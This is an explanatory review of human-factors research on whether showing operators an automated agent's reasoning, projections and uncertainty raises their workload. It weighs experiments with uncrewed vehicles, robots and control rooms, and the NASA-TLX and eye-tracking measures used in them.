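# Does agent transparency raise operator workload? Evidence from reviews, meta-analyses and experiments

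## What transparency and workload mean, and why one might raise the other

Agent transparency is the practice of showing a human operator what an automated agent is doing, why it is doing it and what it predicts will happen next. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have proposed it because people who supervise capable automation lose track of it, and then accept its mistakes or override its good advice. But more information on the screen may also mean more work for an already busy operator. Experimenters have been testing this possibility for over a decade.

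One example is the task in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), in which an operator sends uncrewed drones, boats and ground vehicles on search missions. For each mission, a map shows two vehicles and a search area, and the operator must pick the vehicle that does better on three quantities: travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. Percentages show how much each quantity counts for that mission. Symbols on the map mark rain and other conditions that raise or lower a quantity for any vehicle whose path crosses them. A decision aid, the Recommender, proposes one vehicle as Plan A. The operator has 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other vehicle, Plan B, and knows that the Recommender is sometimes wrong.

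At low transparency, the operator sees little besides the advice and a table of the three quantities for both vehicles, with taller rows for the quantities that count more. To check the advice, the operator has to work out the effect of the rain unaided. At high transparency, the table also marks which vehicle the Recommender rates as better on each quantity. Bar graphs show the scores it calculated, and labels above each bar show the conditions it took into account and how much it added or subtracted for each. If the Recommender overlooks some rain on the blue vehicle's path, the rain symbol appears on the map but not on the graph. An attentive operator can catch the error by comparing the two, whereas at low transparency they would have to redo the calculation.

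### Agents, transparency and situation awareness

The Recommender is an agent in the broad sense common in this literature, meaning an automated system that advises an operator or acts with some independence under human supervision. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) distinguishes rule-based automation, such as a programmable thermostat, from autonomous systems that learn and are harder to predict, and allows for agents in both categories. Much of the research uses "automation" and "agent" interchangeably, as *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) points out. The difference matters little for workload, since a person has to judge a machine's output in either case.

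"Transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. Designers of remotely operated robots sometimes use it to mean that the operator sees *through* the machine. Fast responses and an immersive display let the operator handle a distant object as if nothing stood in between. In research on workload, it means that the operator sees *into* the machine, and the display makes the agent more noticeable.

Even within the second meaning, definitions differ. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as how well an interface lets an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Bhaskara's definition refers to the operator's awareness of these things. The difference affects how to read the experiments because experimenters control only what the screen shows. An operator who never looks at the bar graphs has a highly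 transparent display but very little awareness of the agent's reasoning.

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, also supplied the scheme that many experiments use to decide what to display. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model has three levels:

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered.
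- Level 3 covers the outcomes it projects, with their likelihood and uncertainty.

In the vehicle task, low transparency corresponds roughly to Level 1 and high transparency to all three levels together.

The SAT model borrows from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which is an operator's perception of what is happening, understanding of what it means and projection of what will happen next. The three SAT levels describe information about the agent rather than the operator's awareness. Chen and colleagues did not think every display needed all three, and suggested that the proposed action and its projected outcome might be enough under time pressure. Experimenters have mostly added the levels cumulatively, so the kind of information changes as the amount increases. This makes it hard to attribute a change in workload to either one.

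### What counts as workload

Workload can be defined as the demand a task places on an operator's limited mental capacity, though researchers have long disagreed about the definition. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, compiled 68 definitions and concluded that none is universally accepted. Some treat workload as a property of the task, others as the effort a person puts in, and others as the gap between the capacity a task requires and the capacity available.

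*A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* distinguishes task load, the duties a job imposes on a person, from workload, the person's experience of carrying them out. This distinction is useful however workload is defined. Three extra bar graphs put more on the screen, but whether they raise workload depends on what the operator does with them and what the operator would have done without them.

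### The two opposed predictions

There are good reasons to expect transparency either to raise or to lower workload. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes both for talking robots in cars. A robot that explains an abnormal road condition can spare the driver some guesswork, but a long-winded explanation of its decision takes mental capacity to follow.

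Chen and colleagues themselves expected workload to rise with the level of information, because the operator has more to take in. The operator has to find each new element on the display, read it, relate it to the advice, and remember the result while consulting the next element. This uses capacity that the decision also needs. A crowded layout also hides the older information, so even an operator who ignores the explanations may have to search more.

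Transparency may also reduce workload, because a sparse display leaves more work to the operator. In the vehicle task, a careful operator at low transparency must consider six scores (three quantities for each of two vehicles), correct those that the weather affects, remember the corrected values and then weigh them. The high-transparency display makes the corrections, so the operator only has to compare bar lengths. Chen and colleagues also anticipated that an agent that calculates and shows projections would take over some of the computation, which should offset part of the reading. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that an operator does not have to hold in working memory what the screen keeps in view.

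The effect of transparency on workload therefore depends largely on how the operator would otherwise have treated the advice. Checking every recommendation by hand should become easier when the agent's reasoning is visible, but an operator who was accepting recommendations on trust just has more to read. If transparency prompts that operator to start checking, workload may well rise, and the designer may regard the rise as an intended effect of the display.

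The two arguments lead to different expectations for each thing an experimenter can record:

| Measure | If the cost of reading dominates | If the saving dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Workload ratings | Higher at high transparency | Lower at high transparency |
| Decision time | Longer | Shorter |
| Gaze | Longer fixations, wider pupils | Shorter fixations, narrower pupils |
| Performance on a second task | Slower or less accurate | Faster or more accurate |

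When transparency does not change workload ratings, the effort it added may have equalled the effort it saved, or the operators may never have looked at the explanations. Ratings alone cannot separate these possibilities, but records of where people looked can help.

Decision time (how long an operator takes to accept or reject advice or to respond to an event) also differs from workload. An operator with time to spare can read an explanation at leisure, finish later and feel no more loaded. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work to distinguish average workload, which is the intensity of the work, from accumulated workload, which is that intensity added up over time. In an invented example, an operator who works at an intensity of 40 for 10 seconds accumulates 400 units. Working at the same intensity for 15 seconds raises the total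 to 600, but the average is still 40. It is unclear how much each influences the rating a person gives afterwards.

Decision time and workload are more closely linked when there is a deadline. The psychologist Christopher Wickens has defined workload as the time a task requires divided by the time available. On that definition, a decision that grows from 10 to 15 seconds under a 25-second limit raises workload from 40 to 60 percent. Workload can also rise while decision time stays the same, because an operator may keep up the same speed by trying harder.

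### Measuring workload with ratings

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA's Ames Research Center developed for aviation over three years and more than 40 experiments. It is now used well beyond aviation. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, October 2026) still used it for people monitoring autonomous ground and aerial vehicles.

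The questionnaire has two parts. In one, the operator rates the task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high number means more load on all six. In the other part, the operator sees the scales in all 15 possible pairs and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times the operator picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is the sum of the ratings times their weights, divided by 15:

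score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Here is one operator's score, with invented numbers:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Effort | 65 | 4 | 260 |
| Temporal demand | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Performance | 35 | 2 | 70 |
| Frustration | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 865 |

The weighted score is 865/15 = 57.7. According to Babaei and colleagues, the recommended practice is now to drop the weights and take a plain average, because the weighting added little. For this operator the plain average is 265/6 = 44.2. The same answers produce scores more than 13 points apart, so comparing absolute scores across experiments is risky unless the researchers scored them the same way.

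The scoring also affects how much any added workload from transparency would show up. Suppose the bar graphs raise this operator's mental demand from 70 to 80 and change nothing else. The weighted score rises by 3.3 points and the plain average by only 1.7. The plain average can dilute the effect of extra reading and thinking because it gives equal weight to five scales that have little to do with them.

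For comparison, NASA-TLX scores averaged 42 in a survey of 556 papers cited by Babaei and colleagues. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reports that scores across 19 articles on a laboratory multitasking test averaged 25.3 for low-load versions and 62.8 for hard ones, so turning an easy job into a hard one moves the score by nearly 40 points. But people who did nothing except wait still scored above zero, at 12.0 and 14.8 in two samples that Babaei and colleagues mention.

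They list many weaknesses of the questionnaire, and a few bear directly on transparency. A single score for a whole session can hide a short peak of overload. Equal steps on the scale may not correspond to equal steps in workload. High workload can hurt performance, but poor performance can also make a task feel more demanding. This complicates experiments in which transparency improves decisions. Participants in the vehicle task found out after every mission whether they had chosen correctly, so a lower workload rating could partly reflect doing well.

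Instead of the NASA-TLX, that experiment gave participants five seconds after each mission to rate their workload with a single number from 1 (very low) to 10 (very high). Single-item ratings barely interrupt the task, so experimenters can collect them repeatedly and compare trials. But a single number doesn't show where the load came from. An operator who reports a 7 may have been short of time, confused by the graphs, or annoyed.

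### Measuring workload without asking

A secondary task measures workload by how much capacity the main job leaves over. The operator does both at once, and performance on the secondary task, such as watching for threats or answering messages, should get worse as the main job takes up more capacity. *Assessing Perceptual Load and Cognitive Load by Fixation-Related Information of Eye Movements* describes a driving experiment that shows two tasks competing for capacity. Doing arithmetic while following another car delayed drivers' braking by about half a second when that car slowed.

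The method works only if the two tasks compete. According to Wickens's multiple resource theory, people have several partly separate pools of capacity, for example for sight and for hearing, and tasks interfere most when they need the same one. A listening task might therefore miss most of the workload added by reading an extra graph, which a visual task would be more likely to detect. Adding a second task also changes the job, since operators may stop reading explanations they would have welcomed with only one task.

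Eye tracking requires neither a questionnaire nor an extra task. One common measure is fixation duration, the time the eye rests on a point before moving on. Researchers tend to interpret longer fixations as a sign of deeper processing. But a display with more information gives people more to look at, and a long look may only mean that they are using the information as intended.

Pupils widen with mental effort, but *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* lists room lighting, screen brightness, emotional arousal, lack of sleep and caffeine as other influences on pupil size. Screen brightness is a particular problem here because adding graphics to a display may change it. *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* also reports experiments in which pupils widened with difficulty up to a point and then narrowed, so a narrow pupil can mean that a task is easy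 or that it has become too hard.

The many measures of workload are imperfect and often disagree. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) discusses possible solutions to this problem. Babaei and colleagues compared the NASA-TLX with a newer questionnaire in an experiment and found little evidence that the two measure the same thing. An experiment that reports no change in ratings therefore shows that operators did not feel more loaded, but the task may still have taken more of their attention or time.

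### Three ways of summing up the experiments

Most claims about transparency and workload rest on reviews, which come in three kinds. In a narrative review, the author chooses the relevant studies and weighs them by judgment. In a systematic review, the authors fix their search terms and selection rules in advance, so that a reader can retrace why each study is in or out. A meta-analysis converts each study's result into an effect size, the difference between two conditions in units of standard deviation, and pools these statistically. Reviews that do not pool results often use vote counting, a tally of how many studies found a rise, a fall or no difference. This method is weak because it counts an experiment with too few participants to detect a modest rise in workload as evidence that there was none.

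## The Australian defence reviews of 2017 and 2020

Armed forces would like one operator to supervise several uncrewed vehicles, which is demanding even without explanations on the screen. In October 2017 Bhaskara, a psychologist at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, reviewed the five experiments she found that had compared levels of transparency. Hers is a narrative review, because she describes no search procedure.

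The studies had different names for their displays, so she relabelled them on a common scale. Low transparency is a bare recommendation or status display, and medium transparency adds the agent's reasoning. The levels above that add something further, which differs from study to study:

| Task | Added above medium transparency | NASA-TLX | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing plans for uncrewed vehicles | Uncertainty | No difference | No difference |
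| Defending a base with uncrewed vehicles | Predicted outcomes, then uncertainty | Not reported | Not reported |
| Monitoring a robot that accompanies soldiers | Predicted outcomes, then uncertainty | No difference | Not reported |
| Choosing routes for soldiers | Predicted use of resources | Not measured | Longer in one of two experiments |
| Rerouting a convoy | Age of the agent's information | No difference | No difference |

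Jessie Chen, who led the work on the SAT model, co-authored all five studies, so they are closer to a single research programme than to five independent tests.

Bhaskara concludes that transparency "does not appear to affect either operator response time or subjective workload". The table supports this for workload, since none of the three studies that measured it found an effect. The conclusion is less well supported for decision time. Her executive summary lists the route-planning study among those with no effect, although one of its two experiments found a large one.

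She also warns that "providing too much transparency information may overwhelm the operator". This is hard to reconcile with her finding on workload, because overwhelmed operators should report higher workload. She bases the warning on other results, mainly cases in which performance or situation awareness was no better, or was worse, at the highest level of transparency. Either the workload ratings missed an overload, or something other than overload held performance back.

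### Choosing between two plans

The best evidence that transparency need not raise operator workload comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants sent a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles on missions. For each mission, an agent proposed Plan A as its top recommendation and Plan B as the alternative. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels.

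In three of the eight missions, Plan A was the wrong choice because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence. Participants received four messages before each mission, two of which were relevant. To catch a mistake, they had to connect the messages with the agent's proposal.

At low transparency, participants saw only the plan. At medium transparency, a text box explained how factors such as speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities affected the recommendation, and a wheel-shaped graphic showed the same factors as wedges of different sizes and colours. At high transparency, uncertain wedges and vehicle icons were see-through, and the display also described in words what was unknown, such as the effect of fog on speed.

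The next table shows how often participants made the right choice. The rates for low transparency are calculated from the gains that Bhaskara reports. The last row averages the other two, weighted by the ratio of five correct recommendations to three incorrect ones.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (hit rate) | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Incorrect advice rejected (correct rejection rate) | 55% | 67% | 81% |
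| All decisions correct | 68% | 80% | 86% |

Participants at low transparency did little better than an operator who accepted every recommendation without looking, who would have been right 63 percent of the time. Showing the agent's reasoning helped them with both correct and incorrect advice. The uncertainty information raised the hit rate by only 2 percentage points, which was not significant, but it raised the correct rejection rate by 14. Participants apparently used it as a cue to question the agent.

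NASA-TLX ratings did not differ between the three transparency levels, objective workload data showed no rise, and participants took no longer to choose a plan. Each participant worked at all three levels, so the comparison isn't affected by differences between groups, such as one containing more people who rate every task as hard. The result fits the argument that an explanation can save about as much work as it takes to read.

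Mercado and colleagues concluded that the benefits came "without additional costs", which is somewhat stronger than their data support, because a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist. The experiment also made explanations unusually easy to use. The supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so participants never had to check it for mistakes. Operators who have to check the agent's reasoning as well as its conclusion have more work to do.

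The base-defence task was similar, but its results were less clear. Stowers and colleagues first described it in a 2016 conference paper that used three transparency levels, all of which included the agent's reasoning. Hit rates were highest when the display also showed predicted outcomes and uncertainty, but participants rated that display the least usable. As Bhaskara points out, the paper gave no statistics for either finding, so neither is strong evidence.

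*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), a later journal article by much of the same team, found that with more transparency performance was better and workload did not rise significantly, but response times were longer.

### Choosing routes for soldiers

The largest increase in time in the 2017 review comes from *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* (Wright, Boyce and colleagues, 2015). The paper reports two experiments with 60 participants each, 20 at each transparency level. Participants guided a team of soldiers through a simulated city. The simulation paused at each of ten checkpoints, where participants chose one of three routes to the next.

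The team had to arrive with at least 5 units of soldier energy left. In Experiment 2 the team also included a robot, which had to finish with at least 10 units of battery and 10 of fuel.

At low transparency, participants saw a map with the routes coloured green, yellow or red according to how demanding they were. The medium-transparency display added the exact figures for each route in text boxes and a bar graph. The high-transparency display added a second bar graph projecting what the rest of the mission would use up if the participant kept choosing similar routes.

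| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total decision time, Experiment 1 | 85 s | 103 s | 103 s |
| Total decision time, Experiment 2 | 92 s | 158 s | 183 s |
| Robot fuel used, Experiment 2 | 88.7 | 85.5 | 87.6 |
| Participants who ran short of battery or fuel, Experiment 2 | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The time differences in Experiment 1 were not significant. In Experiment 2, participants spent about 9 seconds per checkpoint at low transparency, 16 at medium and 18 at high. The increases from low to medium (1.07 standard deviations) and from low to high (1.45) were large and significant, but the increase from medium to high was not significant.

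Comparing the two experiments shows that adding the robot barely slowed the low-transparency group, who still had three coloured lines to choose from. It added 55 seconds at medium transparency and 80 at high, where participants had two more resources to look up and trade off. The extra time taken with the fuller displays therefore depended on how much participants had to weigh, and a test with a simple decision could easily miss it.

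The extra time also shrank with practice. Participants at high transparency were slowest at the first two checkpoints, then took about as long as those at medium transparency. By the tenth checkpoint, both groups were almost as fast as the low-transparency group. Much of the extra time seems to have gone into learning what to look at, which would matter less to an operator who used the display every day.

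Wright and colleagues did not measure workload, which they list as a limitation, so it is unknown whether the participants also felt a higher workload. The simulation waited for them, so they could spend extra seconds on a route without falling behind on anything else. The same 9 extra seconds could be serious for an operator with a deadline.

Wright and colleagues doubted that longer decision times meant overload, because the slower groups managed the robot's resources better. More than half of the low-transparency group failed to bring the robot home with enough battery and fuel, compared with 3 of 20 in the high-transparency group. Yet they also conclude that there is a limit to how much information people can process when working with an agent, and Bhaskara gives a similar warning.

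### Does worse performance at the highest level mean overload?

That warning rests partly on the fuel figure in the table. Bhaskara reports that participants used significantly more fuel at high transparency than at medium, and suggests that the projections may have hindered them. She relied on a five-page conference paper about the experiments, and the full Army report gives the claim less support.

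In that report, the overall difference in fuel use between the three groups just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, with a p-value of 0.053. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the displays had no real effect. Wright and colleagues report no test of high against medium transparency, but the test that reproduces their results for the other two pairs gives a p-value of about 0.11. Two participants ran short of fuel at high transparency and three at medium, so the small difference in average consumption did not lead to more failures.

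The convoy experiment is a firmer example. Participants at medium transparency, who saw a reason such as dense fog for each suggested detour, accepted fewer incorrect recommendations than those at low transparency. This benefit disappeared at high transparency. But the high-transparency display added only one item, the time since the agent had received the report, so the amount of added information seems unlikely to have overwhelmed participants.

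The number was hard to interpret, though. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or thickened, and the operator has to guess which. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, attribute an increase in effort and in complacent behaviour to this ambiguity. Complacent operators went along with the agent when they should have questioned it. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming and Its Effect on Complacent Behavior*, also links the harm to ambiguous information, and suggests that knowing more about the surroundings may reduce it. If so, more information of the right kind would help some operators who seem overloaded.

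Ambiguity does not rule out workload as part of the explanation, because one ambiguous item can load an operator more than several clear ones. The number of items on a display is therefore a poor guide to how much effort it takes to read. A designer who responded to the convoy result by removing the agent's reasoning would remove the part that helped.

Operators may also fail to benefit from the highest level of transparency because they ignore the information it adds. Most participants in the route-planning experiments did not find the projections of resource use helpful. Wright and colleagues suspected they had not trained people well enough to use them. At high transparency in Experiment 2, participants split about equally between four preferred sources of information, and many of those who failed the mission relied on sources that did not suit the task.

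In the experiment with the soldiers' robot, situation awareness was best when the display included predicted outcomes but not uncertainty. Bhaskara takes this to support the view that too much information can be a bad thing, but the drop when uncertainty was added was not significant. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), an overview of the Army research programme, concludes more modestly that the uncertainty information brought no further benefit in that task.

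The claim that the highest level of transparency is not always best therefore holds up, and the convoy experiment supports it most strongly. This does not show that the highest level overloads people. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the highest level added information about the agent's uncertainty and produced the best decisions. Adding uncertainty information brought no benefit with the soldiers' robot. The value of a piece of information seems to depend on whether the operator has a decision to make with it. Participants choosing between two plans could act on a warning that the agent was unsure, whereas those following the robot mainly had to watch it, look out for threats and answer questions.

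### Two experiments outside the review

Evidence beyond the five studies was available in 2017. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues reported a trial for the US Army Research Laboratory in which 45 students monitored a robot vehicle as it crossed a map. The researchers predicted that workload would rise with transparency, but it did not.

The students worked in three groups of 15. One group saw icons for the current state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. A second group also saw coloured zones that marked hazards, such as shelling or rough ground, and relatively safe places. The third group's display faded the zones whose details were uncertain and added icons for the robot's expected condition at the end of the route.

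The average NASA-TLX scores were 38.1, 37.2 and 41.4, in order of increasing transparency. Neither these scores nor the single ratings the students gave during each scenario differed significantly between the groups.

Boyce and colleagues say that the trial is better treated as a pilot study, and the results support this. The high-transparency group scored 3.3 points above the low-transparency group, but there were so few students, and their scores varied so much, that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 16. Since the gap between easy and hard versions of a laboratory task is nearly 40 points, the trial could have missed a rise that operators would care about.

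Another reason for caution is that the students may have paid little attention to the extra information. When the researchers asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 students in the high-transparency group named the icons for the robot's current state, which every group had. None mentioned the predicted states or the markings for uncertainty. If so, the trial shows only that people can ignore extra information with little added workload. An operator who needed that information might have reported a different workload.

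In the other experiment, by contrast, transparency raised workload. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes this 2014 work by Helldin and colleagues, in which operators identified targets with the help of an automated classifier. Information about the classifier's uncertainty and the accuracy of its sensors led to more correct identifications and greater trust, but also slowed decisions. Mercado and colleagues likewise contrast their result with earlier research that had found such drawbacks.

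Counting both experiments would change the tally of studies with no effect on workload from three out of three to four out of five, though one of those four is the small trial by Boyce and colleagues.

### The 2020 review and the pupil evidence

Bhaskara reviewed the subject again in 2020, in a journal article with Skinner and Shayne Loft. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, it compared two models of transparency and reviewed five experiments that had applied them. The models were the SAT model and one by Joseph Lyons, which covers what a robot should convey about its purpose, its task, its surroundings and how it analyses information. Lyons also wanted robots to communicate what they detect about the human, including fatigue or distress, so that a robot could offer to take over when a person was struggling.

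The 2020 review was more cautious about workload than the 2017 review. It found emerging evidence that transparency helps operators use automation accurately, and possible evidence that it improves situation awareness. It also found a potential increase in workload, which was reflected in pupil diameter in one study. More transparency did not consistently improve performance, and the effect seemed to depend on the context and the type of information. The summary of the review by van de Merwe and colleagues includes no conclusion about decision time.

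The pupil result probably comes from the convoy experiment. Mercado and colleagues reported no rise in objective workload, and the Army overview reports no difference in workload for the soldiers' robot. But in the convoy experiment, Wright and colleagues found that physiological measures did not match the overall NASA-TLX score, which fell slightly as participants saw more of the agent's reasoning.

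If this identification is right, the two reviews disagree about workload partly because they relied on different measures from the same experiment. In 2017 Bhaskara cited only its NASA-TLX scores and counted it as a study with no effect. The 2020 review treated it as possible evidence of higher workload because of its pupil data. In Loft's later work in Western Australia, Tatasciore et al. (2024) report that perceived workload was lower with more transparency. Those ratings don't support an increase in workload, but the earlier evidence for one came from pupil data rather than ratings.

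## The Norwegian systematic review of 17 experiments

Two reviews from 2020, one by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft and the other by Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, each covered five experiments. That is too few to tell whether the effect of transparency depends on the operator's job. The systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues, published online in 2022 and in print in 2024, covers 17. The researchers work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and assesses industrial risks, and at the University of South-Eastern Norway. They wanted to know whether transparency could be a "free lunch" that helps people oversee automation without losing its benefits.

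### Search and selection

Van de Merwe and his two co-authors searched Scopus, IEEE Xplore and Web of Science for papers with keywords from each of three groups: machines (such as "robot" or "agent"), properties (such as "transparent" or "explainable") and outcomes (such as "workload" or "situation awareness"). The search covered January 2000 to 5 January 2021 and returned 1,714 records, including 139 duplicates. After screening titles and abstracts, they kept 59 papers, and after reading those in full, they kept 17 (11 journal articles and six conference papers). Van de Merwe read all 59, his co-authors independently read 25 of them, and the three settled their disagreements in a workshop.

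The review required each paper to report an experiment that compared degrees of transparency in a safety-critical field and measured at least one of situation awareness, workload and operator performance. It excluded technical reports, books and book chapters, as well as studies that measured only trust or usability. A paper could therefore qualify without reporting workload results. One of the 17 listed two workload questionnaires but gave no results for either.

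The review appears to omit some of the known evidence that transparency slows decisions or raises workload. None of its 17 tasks matches the Army's route-planning experiments, in which fuller displays slowed decisions, or the convoy experiment, which probably supplied the pupil data. The target-identification experiment by Helldin and colleagues, in which transparency raised workload, has no match either. The full account of the route-planning experiments is an Army technical report, which the review's rules excluded. Van de Merwe and colleagues accept that they probably missed research that appeared in reports or used other terms for transparency. The rules would also exclude reports that found no such effects, so it is hard to say which way the selection biases the result.

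### Who took part

Nine of the 17 studies were military, and most of these concerned drones or support for ground troops. Cars, civil defence and civil aviation had two studies each, and nuclear power and robotics had one each. Eight of the 17 based their displays on the SAT model. Jessie Chen co-authored at least five of them, so this larger collection still relies on the research programme that dominated Bhaskara's 2017 review.

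The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Twelve studies used participants without expertise in the task, typically students or local residents who took part for course credit or money. The review counts four studies with experts, but the experts in two of these were car drivers. Only the nuclear operators and the airline pilots had professional training for the simulated job.

The lack of experts could bias the workload results in either direction. Novices may find explanations harder to read than professionals would, and the extra decision time in the route-planning experiments shrank with practice. But a student in a laboratory has fewer other duties than an operator on shift, and so has more capacity for reading.

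### What the operators had to do

Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted the studies by the operator's role. In six of them, participants responded to proposals. Two of these, by Mercado and colleagues and by Stowers and colleagues, had participants choose plans for defending a base with uncrewed vehicles. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) used an earlier version of the vehicle-selection task with the Recommender. In a study by Roth and colleagues (2020), participants checked an agent's plans for a helicopter flying with drones against constraints they had learned beforehand. Göritzlehner and colleagues (2014) asked people playing air traffic controllers to accept or reject advice on keeping aircraft apart. Sadler and colleagues (2016) had airline pilots check the diversions a flight planner proposed for aircraft that could not land at their destination.

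In another five studies, participants supervised the agent, watching it and taking over when necessary. Skraaning and Jamieson (2021), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested licensed crews in a simulated nuclear control room. Guznov, Lyons and colleagues (2020) studied a ground robot that sent its supervisor text messages. Two papers by T. Chen, Campbell and colleagues (2014 and 2015) were about drones. In the fifth study, probably by Sanders and colleagues (2014), participants steered a soldier through a simulated environment and helped his robot decide where to go.

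Participants in the remaining six studies only monitored. Selkowitz and colleagues (2015 and 2017) and Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) used the soldiers' robot. Du and colleagues (2019) and Pokam and colleagues (2019) put people in self-driving vehicles where they never had to intervene. Panganiban, Matthews and Long (2020) gave participants an automated wingman, an aircraft that flew alongside theirs and dealt with enemy missiles.

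The workload results look like this:

| Operator's role | Study | Workload with more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to proposals | Mercado and colleagues | No difference |
| | Stowers and colleagues | No significant rise |
| | Roth and colleagues | No difference |
| | Bhaskara and colleagues; Göritzlehner and colleagues; Sadler and colleagues | No difference, where measured |
| Supervising | T. Chen and colleagues (two papers) | Lower |
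| | Skraaning and Jamieson | Lower in two experiments, no difference in a third |
| | Guznov and colleagues | Higher |
| | Sanders and colleagues | No difference, where measured |
| Monitoring only | Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) | Longer fixations, counted as higher |
| | Panganiban and colleagues | Lower |
| | Wright and colleagues (2020) | No difference |
| | Selkowitz and colleagues (2015); Du and colleagues; Pokam and colleagues | No difference, where measured |

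Two papers thus found a rise and four found a fall, while the others that reported workload found no difference.

### The two increases

In the experiment by Guznov and colleagues, participants watched a simple robot drive along a track and put it back on course whenever it strayed. The robot's text messages always described what it detected and what it was doing, for example that there was an obstacle on the right and it was turning left. At higher transparency, the messages also gave the expected result, such as avoiding a collision. Workload ratings on the NASA-TLX rose with transparency, but neither situation awareness nor performance improved.

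This is what we would expect if an explanation takes effort to read and saves none. Most people can guess why a robot turns away from an obstacle, so the longer message gave them more to read without saving them any reasoning. But Guznov and colleagues describe their overall results as a mixture of benefits and limitations, so the messages may have helped in some other way.

The rise came from the physical demand scale, which is odd for a task that added only words. The researchers suggested that participants experienced the extra reading as physical effort. That is plausible, but chance could also have played a part. If six independent scales each have a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 percent. The NASA-TLX scales are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide. The rise is evidence of an added burden, but it is weaker evidence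 of *mental* workload than a rise in mental demand or effort would have been.

The other increase was in how long people's eyes rested on the display at a time, which rose when the soldiers' robot showed more about its reasoning and predictions. This result seems to come from the 2017 experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, for which *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports no difference in workload. If so, the same experiment would count as an increase or as no change depending on the measure, and only one of the review's two increases would come from a questionnaire.

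### The decreases

T. Chen and colleagues, a different group from Jessie Chen's, best illustrate how an explanation can save work. Their participants monitored several drones, manually steered them around hazards and marked items of interest in a target area. The more transparent drones displayed their past, present and projected flight paths and sent messages about what they could still do unaided. One such message was a request for the operator to control altitude and speed while the drone followed its own path.

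With this information, participants rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX and had better situation awareness. There was also some evidence that they began evasive manoeuvres sooner and found more of the items. This is probably because the message identified which part of the flying needed a human, so operators didn't have to work that out as the hazard approached. The two papers describe closely related work with the same result, so treating them as independent probably overstates the evidence.

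The nuclear crews rated their task as less complex when the control-room displays showed the automation's activity next to the components it controlled, but not when the information appeared on separate screens.

The wingman experiment is harder to interpret. Participants reported less workload when the wingman told them it intended to support them and correct their errors. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that knowing this led people to put less effort into their own tasks. But the message promised help and contained little that would let anyone check the wingman's reasoning. People who work less hard because they expect a teammate to catch their mistakes are better off only if the teammate does. The lower workload could therefore be an early sign of complacency, which transparency is supposed to prevent.

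A similar doubt applies to the airline pilots, who verified fewer of the planner's proposals when it was more transparent. The screen may have shown them what they needed, or they may have found the explanations convincing enough to stop checking. A workload score would fall in both cases.

### Slower decisions in one experiment but not its twin

The review's results for response time were less consistent than those for workload. Among the studies in which people responded to proposals, one found slower responses, two found faster ones and one found no difference. In the helicopter study, one of the two with faster responses, participants needed less time to judge whether a plan was valid.

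Stowers and colleagues found the slower responses. In one condition, participants saw a map of the vehicles with the routes the agent proposed. Another condition added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest display also described the uncertainties in its plans. The researchers attribute the delay to the time needed to process more information, and consider it a small loss of efficiency.

Mercado and colleagues found no difference in decision time, although their task was very similar and they increased transparency in the same steps. The effect may have differed between the two experiments, for example because one display was easier to read. Or transparency may have caused a modest delay in both, which only Stowers and colleagues detected. Knowing only which result was significant is not enough to choose between these explanations.

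### What the review concludes

Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency has a promising effect on situation awareness and performance "without the cost of added mental workload" when people respond to proposals or supervise. They find the relationship unclear for people who only monitor.

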